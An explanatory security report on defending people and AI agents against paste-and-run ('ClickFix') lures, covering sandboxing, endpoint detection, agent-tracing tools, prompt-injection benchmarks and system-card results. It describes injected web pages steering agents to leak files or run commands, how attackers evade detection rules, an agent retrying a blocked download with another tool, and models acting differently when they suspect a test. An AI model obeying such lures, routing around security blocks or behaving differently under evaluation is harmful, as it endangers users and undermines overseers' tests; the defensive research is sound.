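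| Sandbox | Damage to the files inside, and contact with permitted sites | Reach a file or site that nobody listed |
| No stored credentials | Misuse of any account the agent is signed in to | Work in accounts without help |

The best-known measurement of sandboxing concerns convenience. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that a sandbox had reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use, because commands that couldn't reach anything important no longer needed approval. Fewer prompts could improve safety by reducing approval fatigue, but the 84% figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox stopped.

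### Agents that need real accounts and files

The case for limiting consequences is weakest when an agent's task requires the same abilities an attacker would use. An agent that answers email has to read private messages and send text to other people, and an attacker needs only those two abilities to steal the messages. Sandboxing the computer does not help, because the mailbox is elsewhere and the agent has legitimate access to it.

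OpenAI handles this case by checking outgoing data. A mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The software then either shows the user the information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Apps that ChatGPT builds run in a sandbox with a similar check on unexpected communications. A check that relies on the user's approval has the same weaknesses as any other confirmation gate.

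Paste-and-run lures are easier to contain than prompt injection in general, because they only work if the agent can run commands, which most tasks involving private accounts don't require. A developer can give an email agent a real mailbox and no terminal. An attacker may still trick the agent into leaking a message, but can't make it install malware.

Coding agents are harder to restrict because they need a terminal, usually some network access, and often permission to change a company's code. A sandbox protects the rest of the programmer's computer, but the project's files eventually leave the sandbox. If a malicious command has altered them, the programmer may later run them on an unprotected machine. The programmer can reduce this risk by letting the agent propose changes but not publish them, and by testing the changes in another sandbox first.

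### A disposable computer and a working one

A developer can create a new virtual machine for each task and delete it afterwards. Malware that runs there finds only the files for that task, and it is deleted with the machine. Deletion can't recover anything the malware has already sent out, and it doesn't remove instructions the attacker has left in a memory that the agent keeps between tasks, as in HiddenLayer's demonstration. A careful developer would therefore also discard the memory or check it before the next task.

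A person's computer may hold years of documents, photographs, saved passwords and open accounts, so wiping it after every browsing session would be impractical. Someone could keep a second computer for risky sites, but lures also appear on ordinary sites that have been hacked, so the person wouldn't know when to switch. Most measures for people therefore restrict which programs can run, while those for agents can also limit the data and accounts on the machine.

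An agent loses this advantage when it works on its user's own computer. People often want it there because their files are at hand and they are already logged in to their accounts, but a malicious command the agent runs there has the same access as one the user pasted.

The measures for people protect an agent unevenly. An allowlist should apply to it fully, since the list doesn't depend on who started the program. Turning off the Run dialog stops an agent that works through the screen, but not one that passes commands to a separate tool. If an agent shares its user's account, its history of using the dialog could exempt the owner from Huntress's control, even if the owner has never opened the dialog. Apple's paste alert has the same weakness.

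## Detecting suspicious commands on the machine

A malicious command that gets past the earlier defences still leaves traces when it runs. Endpoint detection software compares these traces with rules for suspicious behaviour. When a rule matches, the software blocks the activity or alerts a security analyst, even if the victim trusted the page.

### What a pasted command leaves behind

Every program has a parent, the program that started it. When someone starts PowerShell from the Run dialog, the parent is normally Windows Explorer, and endpoint software can record this. The record is weak evidence of an attack, because administrators start PowerShell the same way every day.

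The software also records the command line, the full text that started the program. The command line may contain scrambled text, a web address or an instruction to hide the program's window. Many lures add a reassuring message about verification, which may be the only part the victim sees in the dialog. According to *ClickFix Detection Has a RunMRU Blind Spot*, a practitioner's blog post on trackr.live, almost no genuine command contains such a message, so a rule that looks for it raises very few false alarms. Attackers can evade that rule by leaving the message out.

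RunMRU is Windows' history of the commands people enter in the Run dialog. It holds the last 26, according to the security company Rapid7. Microsoft notes that Windows adds an entry only if the program starts, so an empty history doesn't prove that an employee never pasted anything.

The Run dialog accepts at most 259 characters, which is too short for most complete attacks, so the command usually has to download the rest. The download creates a network connection and often new files. Malware meant to stay on the machine also needs persistence, a way to start again after a restart.

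| Record | What it can reveal | A harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Parent program | Someone started PowerShell from the Run dialog | An administrator at work |
| Command line | Scrambled text or a download | A company's installation script |
| Run dialog history | The command a person entered | A repair suggested by the IT department |
| Network connection | A download from an attacker's server | A software update |
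| Startup entry or scheduled task | Malware that will start again | An ordinary program that checks for updates |

### Joining weak signals into an alert

*Malicious Copy and Paste*, a guide from Red Canary, a company that monitors its customers' computers, recommends looking for suspicious command lines together with unusual chains of parent programs. One of its example rules requires PowerShell to run an encoded command, connect to an outside server and write a program file to the disk. In 2025 Red Canary detected 448 threats that used paste-and-run lures, affecting 13.9% of its customers.

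Suppose that ten of a million program launches are malicious. If an encoded command appears in 80% of malicious launches and 1% of harmless ones, a rule based on that signal alone would raise eight correct alerts and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose also that 90% of malicious launches and 5% of harmless ones connect to an outside server, and that 80% of malicious launches and 1% of harmless ones write a program file. If the signals are independent, a rule that requires all three would raise about six correct alerts and five false ones. That is few enough false alerts for the rule to be usable, but it would miss about four attacks instead of two.

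These invented numbers make the rule look better than it is, because real signals aren't independent. A company's own installation script may well do all three things, and it may run on every computer on the same morning. trackr.live advises analysts to exempt such scripts individually, by digital signature, location or exact command, and to leave the rule on.

Microsoft combines signals within a single Run dialog entry. An entry is worth checking if it names a program that can download or run code. It is more suspicious if it also contains a shortened web address, a file name that disguises the file's type, or a message about human verification. Microsoft warns that unrelated activity can also trigger many of its ClickFix alerts.

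### Before, during and after execution

The best time to block a command is before it runs. Microsoft Defender can block a program based on its command line, and a Windows component called the Antimalware Scan Interface lets antivirus software inspect scripts that PowerShell is about to run. Scrambling a script helps the attacker less against this inspection, because PowerShell needs the readable version to run it.

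If the command has already started, the software can still block its download. Microsoft turned to this method after its analysts found that people on thousands of devices a month were running ClickFix commands in early 2025, even with endpoint detection switched on. Microsoft doesn't say how many other commands its software stopped, so a failure rate can't be calculated from that count. Microsoft's researchers then automated the collection of scrambled commands from Run dialog histories, extracted the addresses of new malicious sites, and blocked those sites for other customers.

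This uses what happened to one victim to protect the next, but it doesn't help the first victim, and attackers keep changing addresses. In a campaign that Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described in September 2026, the operator of one piece of malware updated the address of its control server 39 times between 16 March and 26 July, or about once every three and a half days (SiliconANGLE, *ClickFix moves into the browser and onto WebDAV, Cisco Talos finds*, 2026). A list of bad addresses has to be updated more often than that to be of much use.

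After the malware has run, analysts can only limit the damage and clean up.

### What a late alert can still achieve

An information stealer can send out passwords and session cookies within minutes, and an alert after that can't undo the theft. The campaign in Talos's report delivered a stealer called Amatera. In one version, its settings listed more than 400 things to collect from browsers, messaging apps, password managers, authenticator apps and cryptocurrency wallets.

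A session cookie shows a website that the user has already logged in, so an attacker who steals one may not need the password or a second factor. When malware steals cookies, trackr.live therefore recommends revoking sessions as well as resetting passwords, so that the stolen cookies stop working. The victim should change passwords on a different computer, because malware on the infected one could capture the new passwords.

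An alert that comes an hour late can still give analysts time to prevent ransomware or extortion, which came weeks later in the cases Beazley Security reconstructed. Analysts can disconnect the computer, find out what ran, and remove every form of persistence. Removing only one may not be enough. In the TerminalFix campaign, which Microsoft described in August 2026, the malware created both a startup entry and a task that started it again every 60 minutes.

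TerminalFix also shows why the response has to extend beyond the infected computer. The malware listed the company's administrators and servers, then opened a hidden connection through which the attacker could reach other machines on the internal network. Microsoft didn't see the attacker go further in the case it analysed, but it still advises organisations to look for intrusions on other machines and to replace every credential accessible from the infected one, including those of administrators who control the whole network.

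Even a prompt response can't undo some losses. A victim can cancel a session but usually can't reverse a cryptocurrency payment. Delay can also leave the defender without detection software, because one branch of the Talos campaign installed malware that shut down security programs.

### How detection has held up as lures moved

Most organisations write their first ClickFix detection rule for the Run dialog history, according to trackr.live. Such rules do catch attacks. Rapid7 says its rule raised an alert when a suspicious program appeared in a customer's history, with a web address that seemed to impersonate the AI tool Claude.

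In 2025 some lures began sending people to File Explorer's address bar. trackr.live explains that commands entered there leave nothing in the Run dialog history, so a rule that relies on that history misses them. But Explorer is still the parent program, so a rule based on parent programs and command lines can cover both the address bar and the Run dialog. The rule should check several generations of parents, because some lures start a genuine Microsoft script that then starts PowerShell.

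heise online's *Users start malware* notes that the February 2026 switch to Windows Terminal avoided detections written for the Run dialog. The pasted command then unpacked more programs, created scheduled tasks and added exceptions to Microsoft Defender. Ordinary users rarely change their antivirus settings like this, so these later steps gave defenders new evidence, although the attack was well under way by then.

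TerminalFix used the same entry point for a more elaborate attack. Microsoft thinks sending people to a terminal makes long scripts more likely to run successfully. The attackers also hid their code behind things a scanner would normally trust. They loaded it into a signed Windows program, concealed parts of it in image files, and ran their connection tool with an official copy of Python. The connection looked like an ordinary encrypted web session.

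A check on each program's reputation would have found little wrong, but the behaviour was odd. The Windows program was running from the wrong folder, and an ordinary employee's computer was suddenly searching for administrators. Microsoft lists alerts for five stages of the attack, from the pasted command to the hidden connection, but doesn't report which alerts came first on real victims' computers or how often they stopped the attack.

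The Talos report of 8 September 2026 covers a campaign that most of these rules can't detect. Victims put the attackers' script into their own browser, at first through the address bar and from mid-April through a browser extension. Because the script ran inside the browser, it didn't start a new program with a suspicious parent or leave an entry in the Run dialog history. It replaced cryptocurrency deposit addresses on two trading sites with the attackers' own.

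Infosecurity Magazine's *ClickFix Moves into the Browser to Steal Cryptocurrency* reports that the script fetched its code from a public Google spreadsheet, using requests that resembled ordinary web traffic. Talos collected 21 versions of the code, which did the same thing but had different scrambling and variable names. Talos reported the documents to Google in April, and the campaign returned within a week on a new spreadsheet. Google received further reports, but the replacement documents were still online on 11 August.

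The campaign was small. Talos traced about $10,000 in payments and thinks the real total is higher. The lures targeted people willing to exploit a supposed flaw in a trading site, so most employees would have had no reason to follow them. Talos is more concerned that others will copy the method. It advises companies to restrict browser extensions according to people's jobs and to look for requests to Google Docs from sessions that show no other use of it. That check could raise many false alarms in a company that uses Google Sheets to feed data into other web pages.

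Cisco Talos published a report on a second campaign the same day, which it had begun investigating after seeing the malware run at a Ukrainian government organisation. That campaign still sent Windows users to the Run dialog, so the older rules for detecting Run dialog use are still useful. In July 2026, trackr.live's *ClickFix’s Cleanest Artifact Is RunMRU. The 2026 Variants Walked Away From It* described the Run dialog history as specific and easy to check, but advised defenders to label it as a narrow signal, not as coverage of ClickFix in general.

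### Rules for events that nobody logged

Some rules fail because the computer never recorded the event. Many companies collect Windows activity with Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that logs only the events its settings specify. trackr.live found that many of these settings files, including some that companies widely copy, leave out the Run dialog history, so rules that search it for suspicious entries have no data to check.

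This failure can last for months because a rule that receives no data raises no alerts, which is also what happens when there are no attacks. The rule may even have passed a test if someone added the Run dialog setting by hand on the test machine but nowhere else. Microsoft also recommends a setting that records the scripts PowerShell runs, and a rule that needs those records won't work on any computer where the setting is off.

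Someone has to produce a harmless version of the event on an ordinary employee's computer and confirm that an alert reaches the analyst, because checking the rule's logic won't reveal the problem. Red Canary points to free tests that produce a harmless event by opening the calculator.

Companies also discard the evidence to save money. Windows records so many settings changes that keeping them all searchable for 90 days is expensive. trackr.live suggests keeping the Run dialog entries easily searchable and moving the rest to cheaper storage.

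### When an agent runs hundreds of commands a day

Most rules for pasted commands assume that users seldom run commands, but coding agents run many. Suppose 200 office workers start a total of 1,000 commands a day, while the agents of 200 developers start 100,000. A rule that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless commands would raise one false alarm a day among the office workers and 100 among the developers.

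The agents' commands also look more suspicious than a typical person's. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examined a week of activity on customers' Windows computers in June 2026. Rules against credential theft accounted for 56.2% of the blocks on activity started by agents, and rules against suspicious ways of running code accounted for 28.8%, based on the number of machines affected. These figures show which kinds of rule the agents set off, but not how often. Sophos says the shift in what counts as normal is not yet large.

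In one case, an agent automating a browser used PowerShell to decrypt the browser's stored data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but an information stealer does the same thing. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a genuine Python installer with a Windows tool that attackers often misuse. After Sophos' software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to a second such tool. Analysts used to treat that kind of persistence as a sign of a human intruder, since a simple malicious script would just fail.

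The security software company Elastic described a more ambiguous case from a developer's Mac in July 2026. Commands run under Claude Code sent login details to a temporary web address, made a local program reachable from the internet, and installed startup items to keep it reachable. The developer may have been setting up remote access to a private dashboard, but an intruder could have left the same records, and Elastic didn't determine which it was.

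### Which signals keep their meaning

Elastic recommends basing alerts on the outcomes of an agent's activity rather than its volume. An agent starting another program is useful background but shouldn't raise an alert by itself. Stolen credentials, a hidden connection into the computer or a new startup item should still raise one, even when the parent process is a trusted agent. Sophos takes a similar approach. It would adjust some rules for known agents but leave others in place because the activity is risky whoever started it.

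The table applies this to the signals of a paste-and-run attack. The judgements about agents are partly inference, because neither company tested agents with lures.

| Signal | On an office worker's computer | When a coding agent is at work |
|---|---|---|
| PowerShell or a terminal starts | Unusual | Almost meaningless |
| Run dialog history | Narrow but useful | Useful only if the agent works through the screen and uses the dialog |
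| Encoded or oddly formatted command | Strong when combined with other signals | Weaker, because agents write such commands themselves |
| A download followed by a new program | Suspicious | Weak, because agents install software routinely |
| Repeated attempts with different tools | Suggests a human intruder | Weak |
| Contact with a known malicious site | Strong | Strong |
| Access to stored passwords | Strong | Still worth an alert, but with more harmless cases |
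| New startup item or hidden connection | Strong | Still worth an alert |

The signals that become less useful are mostly the early ones, such as an unusual program starting or a download. The signals that remain useful appear later, when the attacker may already have what they wanted. An employer that relies on endpoint detection alone will therefore tend to catch a deceived agent later than a deceived accountant.

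An employer could regain some early warning by applying different rules to different agents. For example, the rules for an office worker suit an agent that only books travel. This works only if the software can tell which agent is acting, which is easier if the agent has its own account on the computer.

### Tying a command to the agent and its task

Endpoint software records that a command ran, but the reason is in the agent's history. OpenAI uses both to monitor its staff's use of Codex. When an endpoint alert involves Codex, an AI system examines the user's original request, the approvals, the tool results and any blocked network connections, then sends its analysis to the security team. In a paste-and-run attack, the agent's history could show that the user asked for a price list and that the agent downloaded a program right after reading a web page.

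Uber has published the most detailed results from a company-wide system of this kind. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes software that reads the files where coding tools store their conversations and links each user request to the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. A fast model screens each session and passes anything doubtful to a slower one, which can look up company policy and inspect the tools' source code. By publication, the system covered more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day.

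On a benchmark of 302 tasks, the system detected 28 of 42 attacks (67%) and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three competing detectors each raised between 30 and 40 false alarms and caught fewer attacks. In daily use at Uber, though, 49% of the alerts that reached human analysts were false. These results are compatible because, even with no false alarms in 260 tasks, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or around 120 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. Li and colleagues add that real attacks are much rarer at Uber than in the benchmark, and that many of the false alarms came from long, complicated sessions.

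The system also caught a staged attack in which a deceptive prompt told an agent to download and run code as part of a supposed test, which is quite close to a paste-and-run lure. But the software collects its records only once an hour, and Li and colleagues found that exposed credentials had often left the company before an alert appeared. They therefore added a check to block text that looks like a password or access key before the prompt reaches the agent. Of the 212 items it flagged, 206 were real credentials.

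Another weakness of reading an agent's own files is that a malicious command running with the user's privileges might be able to alter them. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose signed records that would reveal tampering and link each session to what it produced. They note that the industry has no widely adopted standard for such records.

### Tracing a command back to the page

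*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Linux tool that watches the agent from the operating system, so it doesn't rely on the agent's files. The tool captures messages between the agent and its model where they are unencrypted, and separately records the programs, files and connections the agent uses. It then matches these actions to the messages. An action probably belongs to a message if the agent's process or one of its descendants carried it out, it followed the message within a fraction of a second, and it includes a file name or address from the message.

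The researchers tested this on an agent told to build a program. The project's documentation directed the agent to a web page with hidden instructions, and the agent read a system file of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. The tool recorded the whole sequence, from opening the page to sending the file, and reduced 521 events to 37. A second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. The monitoring slowed the agent by an average of 2.9%. The researchers staged only one attack, so the test doesn't establish a detection rate.

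Matching by time and ancestry fails when a malicious command schedules a task for later, because the operating system starts that task itself, perhaps after the agent has closed. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each exchange with the model a label that spreads to whatever the agent touches. A file the agent writes gets the label, and any program that later opens the file inherits it. In the paper's test, a task that ran an hour after the agent created it could still be traced to the original exchange. The tool made agents take 4.5% to 8% longer.

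If every program that opens a labelled file passes the label on, labels may eventually spread to much of the computer. Bao and colleagues limit this spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt and keeping only a link to the old one. They haven't measured how often their tool labels something wrongly or loses a connection.

Both tools could in principle identify a lure page, because the model must receive the page's text or a screenshot before it can act on the page. This would give investigators much of the record of origin that Jones and colleagues found missing from computer-use agents. But both are Linux research tools, and the lures in this section target Windows and Macs. Neither would help with an agent that runs on its developer's servers, where the customer can't monitor the operating system.

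### Stopping the agent before the command runs

Some commercial products have begun to do this analysis before a command runs. Microsoft Defender now connects to coding agents at the points where they let outside software inspect their work. According to Microsoft, it can detect an injected instruction in what the agent reads, then block or record the agent's next action. It first supported Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line version, and Microsoft says support for OpenClaw and Codex will follow. The security analyst receives an alert with session details, and the user sees a notice. Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, listed the feature as a preview in June. In July, CrowdStrike announced similar protection for Claude Code in *Falcon AIDR Now Protects Copilot Studio Agents and Claude Code* (2026) and argued that traditional endpoint controls can't see the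 prompt or the tool call.

These products protect only the agents they know about. Defender's inventory lists each combination of user, device and agent type once, so Claude Code in 15 project folders appears as a single entry, according to Microsoft. An analyst can use the inventory to see which agents are on a computer, but still needs the session's records to link a command to a task. An employee may also run an agent that the company has never approved, such as a short script that sends requests to a model. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a free Windows tool that looks for such agents by combining weak signals about the software and the online service it contacts. The tool reads only records that Windows already keeps.

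When an agent has run a malicious command, the analyst should take all the response steps that apply to people, and also stop the session, save its log before anything deletes it, and cancel the access keys the agent was using. The analyst should also check the agent's memory and instruction files. In another test by Bao and colleagues, one session wrote a malicious instruction into a project file, and a later, separate session read the file and ran the command in response to an ordinary request. Cleaning the computer but keeping that file would have left the attack in place. If the log identifies the lure page, the company can block it for every other agent and employee.

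## Testing the defences and choosing a combination

Few vendors have published evidence that their defences reduce infections from paste-and-run lures, so defenders have to do much of the testing themselves. For both people and agents, the main thing to measure is how many who encounter a lure run the command.

### Testing people with harmless lures

An employer can send staff to an imitation lure page whose command only records that someone ran it. The test should count separately how many people open the page, paste the command, run it and report it, because a single failure rate would not show where people stopped. If 80 people paste the command but only 30 run it, something stopped the other 50 between those two steps, perhaps a paste warning.

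The employer usually has to let the simulation through its email filters and browser blocks, or nobody would see it. The test therefore measures only what happens after a lure arrives. Paste warnings and limits on programs should stay on, because the employer is testing those too.

The employer can test a new measure by giving it to a random half of the staff and sending everyone the same lure on the same day. Comparing this spring's test with one from last autumn that used a different lure would give much weaker evidence, because the wording of the message can affect the results more than the defence does, as it did in the San Diego phishing trial.

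The reporting rate matters because one early report can protect everyone else. If 100 employees receive a lure and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The security team will almost certainly hear about it. An employer with a 5% reporting rate may therefore gain more from faster reports than from more reports, so the time from the lure's first arrival to the first report is also worth recording.

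Real infections are the best measure in principle, but most employers have too few of them. Suppose an employer has 5,000 staff, 1% of whom would suffer an infection from a lure each year, and it gives half the staff a control that halves the risk. It should expect about 25 infections in the unprotected half and 12 or 13 in the other. Chance could almost explain a gap of that size, so about half of such trials would miss the benefit. An employer with 500 staff would learn almost nothing from its infection count. Simulated lures, which ask staff to run a harmless command, produce larger numbers. If 5% of the unprotected half ran the command and the control again halved the risk, the employer with 5,000 staff would be comparing about 125 people with 62, which is a clear difference.

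Comparing infection counts before and after a change is even less reliable, because criminals' campaigns vary from month to month. A fall in alerts may also mean the computers have stopped recording the relevant events.

### Testing an agent in an isolated environment

An agent's developer can run the same test thousands of times without bothering anyone. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) describes a suitable environment, which combines isolated websites with a desktop from OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. The agent can therefore move between the browser and other programs, as it must in a paste-and-run attack. Each test's configuration sets the malicious content, its location and the starting state of the machine. After the run, a program inspects the machine to see whether the agent completed the harmful task.

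Inspecting the machine is a more reliable way to tell whether an agent ran a malicious command than reading its final message. An agent asked to find a price list can run the command and then report only that it found the list. The command in a test lure could create an empty file, so the checking program would only have to look for that file.

The developer should also record partial failures. An agent that opens a terminal and mistypes the command has done no harm, but it hasn't resisted the lure, and a more capable model would probably type the command correctly. Jones and colleagues make a similar point about ordinary benchmarks, where a low task-completion score can hide that some failures were unsafe.

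The same model can refuse on one run and comply on the next, so each lure needs many runs, with the machine restored to its original state before each one. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent runs in a row, so 300 runs without a failure are reasonable evidence that the failure rate for that lure is below 1%.

An agent that refuses everything would pass this test, so the developer also has to measure how many harmless tasks each defence stops the agent from completing. Three cases would be useful: the same task with no verification check, the same task with a genuine check, and a task in which the user asks the agent to follow a legitimate installation page.

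### What the agent benchmarks include

OS-Harm (Kuntz et al., 2025) tests computer-use agents for deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model. *OSGuard* (2026) argues that many tasks in such benchmarks make the harmful goal or the hostile setting explicit, so it gives agents harmless instructions in environments that aren't openly hostile and checks both their individual actions and the outcome. A paste-and-run lure falls between these designs, because the user's request is harmless and the page is hostile but looks ordinary.

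*RiOSWorld* (2025) examines the risk that an agent ticks a genuine "I'm not a robot" box without the user's permission because it treats the check as a necessary part of the task. A lure relies on the same reasoning, although RiOSWorld's example has no terminal or command.

Two tests in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) come closer. In the first, a false pop-up asked the agent to authorise a change. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the pop-up as suspicious and ignored it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it for a real system message and clicked the button. In the second, the user asked the agent to run a script attached to an email. The script was supposed to change the terminal's appearance but was written to steal access keys. Opus behaved safely in all three runs, and Sonnet in none.

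The models differed sharply, but three runs are little evidence of how safe Opus is. An agent that failed half the time would still pass all three runs one time in eight. The script test also differs from a paste-and-run lure because the user had asked the agent to run the script.

None of these benchmarks or the system-card tests below is known to include a fake verification page that leads to a terminal. The only published test of that sequence appears to be Rehberger's May 2025 demonstration on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is described on Embrace the Red and gives no count of attempts. A general prompt-injection score can't replace such a test, because many injection tests ask for something unrelated to the agent's task, whereas a lure presents its command as part of the task.

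### What the system cards report

The broadest recent comparison is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. Gray Swan worked with the British and American government AI testing institutes and several developers to build a benchmark from attacks that people had written in public competitions. The benchmark uses 1,804 attacks, selected because they worked well across different models, in 37 scenarios covering coding, tool use and control of a computer through its screen. The attacks were meant to steal private data, destroy data, compromise a system or cause unintended payments.

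Anthropic also reports Gray Swan's adaptive tests, in which an automated attacker had practised on the test scenarios. The table gives results from the card of 1 September 2026, without Anthropic's prompt-injection probes and with extended reasoning on.

| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, all scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
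| Fixed attacks, all scenarios | Claude Opus 5 | 1, 10 and 15 | 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% |
| Fixed attacks, all scenarios | Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | 9.2% |
| Fixed attacks, computer-use scenarios only | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | 4.1% |
| Adaptive attacker, computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts; 2 scenarios |
| Older adaptive attacker, coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts; 27 scenarios |
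| Stronger adaptive attacker, coding | Claude Opus 5 | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 90.93% of attempts; all 40 scenarios |

The success rate for the fixed attacks is the probability that at least one of the stated number of attempts works. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from any company other than Anthropic, and most of the others had rates between 24% and 53% after 15 attempts. The comparison isn't quite even, because Anthropic believes Gray Swan tested the other companies' public services, which may have had additional safeguards. Computer use was the weakest area for Fable 5.1 in the fixed test, which matters here because agents encounter lures on a screen.

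Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. The figures date from 7 October 2026, when OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). The failure rates were therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, so the model was far weaker against indirect attacks, the kind that arrive through a web page. The 2.87% is comparable with Anthropic's figures only if the attacks and the number of attempts match.

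Both companies have since released newer models. On 11 November, Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) six days later. Anyone choosing a model should check the latest card for the exact version and settings they plan to use.

### When a 1% risk becomes a 63% risk

An attack that rarely works can still succeed if the attacker keeps trying. Suppose a lure has a 1% chance of deceiving an agent each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

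Real attempts aren't independent, and assuming they are can greatly overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. VentureBeat reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a computer-use system succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78% by the eighth attempt. In Anthropic's test, it took 200 attempts to reach that level.

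Attack attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to exploit than others. Against Opus 5 in the adaptive computer-use test, the attacker succeeded five times in 2,800 attempts, and all five successes were in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have fallen in about four different scenarios.

An agent that falls for lures 1% of the time on average might fall for any lure 1% of the time, or it might resist 99 lures every time and always fall for the hundredth. An attacker who keeps showing the first kind of agent the same page will probably succeed within 100 tries. With the second kind, the attacker has to find the right page, but can then use it against every copy of the agent. A developer can tell the two apart by reporting the results for each lure as well as the average.

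Anthropic's probes stopped more than three-quarters of the stronger attacker's attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1 in coding, but the number of scenarios with at least one success fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40. The probes would therefore help a great deal against an attacker who gets one try, but very little against one who gets 200.

### What happens when a lure avoids two layers

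Suppose 10,000 people are exposed to lures and 1,000 comply. A paste warning stops 60% of those 1,000 attacks, leaving 400. Limits on which programs may run then stop 75% of the remaining 400, leaving 100 infections. Together, the two layers stop 90% of the attacks that deceived someone.

Now suppose attackers find a route that avoids both layers, perhaps because it uses a program that neither one covers. If every lure uses this route, all 1,000 attacks succeed. A more likely case is that some lures use it and others don't:

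| | No lures use the uncovered route | One in five lures uses it | All lures use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who comply | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Left after the paste warning | 400 | 520 | 1,000 |
| Left after the execution limits | 100 | 280 | 1,000 |

In the middle column, the uncovered route accounts for a fifth of the attacks but 200 of the 280 infections. Improving the paste warning so that it stops 80% instead of 60% would prevent 40 infections, while extending both layers to the uncovered route would prevent 180. A defender in this position should look for uncovered routes before improving a layer that already works.

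The numbers are invented, but lures really have moved from the Run dialog to File Explorer and Windows Terminal, and on Macs from Terminal to Script Editor.

The second layer's 75% applies to people who have already ignored the paste warning, so the defender has to measure it on those people, who may be harder to protect than average. For example, Apple doesn't show its paste alert on Macs with developer tools, and an employer is likely to exempt the same developers from limits on running programs. Each layer could then protect most of the staff while both leave out the developers.

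Defences for agents also need to be tested together. Anthropic writes that its probes and its action classifier act at different points, so an attack would have to defeat both independently. The separation makes it less likely that one attack gets past both, but only a test of the whole system can show how often that happens.

### Why good scores can mislead

A fixed set of attacks includes only what earlier attackers thought of, and it becomes easier to pass as developers learn from it. On 25 July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". Five weeks later, Anthropic published the two adaptive coding results for Opus 5 in the table above. On the same 40 scenarios, the attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Opus 5 faced a stronger attacker that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. A low attack success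 rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attacker as to the model's resistance.

A fixed set of attacks can also miss a weakness in how a product's parts work together. Fable 5.1 sometimes hands a request to an older model. On the fixed benchmark, attacks succeeded in 0.06% of runs served by the older model and 0.07% of those served by Fable 5.1, but in the adaptive coding tests, every successful attack came through the older model.

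Anthropic thinks its stronger test attacker has much more freedom than a real one, because real attackers don't know the target's setup and risk detection if they try repeatedly. That is fair for an agent that works only inside one company, but if anyone can buy the agent, an attacker can practise on a private copy without anyone noticing the failures. The attacker still has to guess what the victim will ask the agent to do.

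Test results also depend on the model's settings. Gray Swan found that some results in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labelled "without thinking" although the models had used extended reasoning. In the corrected computer-use results for Opus 5, the attack success rate is 0.18% with reasoning and 3.57% without it, about 20 times higher. A developer who switches reasoning off to save money can't rely on the 0.18% figure.

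Vendors also choose what to measure. VentureBeat noted that Anthropic reported separate rates for different kinds of environment, while the card for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without that breakdown. Google's claim that Chrome is "ten times safer" is based on warnings rather than infections, so it can be accurate without showing defenders how many infections were prevented.

### When a model suspects a test

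A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it than in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines how Anthropic looks for this in its automated audits of behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

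As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspecting a test changes the model's behaviour. In a lure test, suspicion could make the model more careful, which would make the measured rate too low, or it could make the model run the command because it believes nothing real is at stake, which would make the rate too high. Anthropic's audits cover behaviour in general, so the 43% may not apply to lure tests.

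The same concern applies to OpenAI's models. In a September revision to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company wrote of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The card also has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons openly about how it will be graded. Developers can search the records of a lure test for such remarks, but a model may suspect that it is being tested without writing this down.

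A better check is to run the same lure in two environments. One has obvious signs of a test, such as empty folders and invented company names, and the other is built to resemble a computer in daily use. If the agent refuses much more often in the first, the developer should distrust that result and make the test more realistic. Similar results in both would be reassuring, though the agent might have recognised both as tests.

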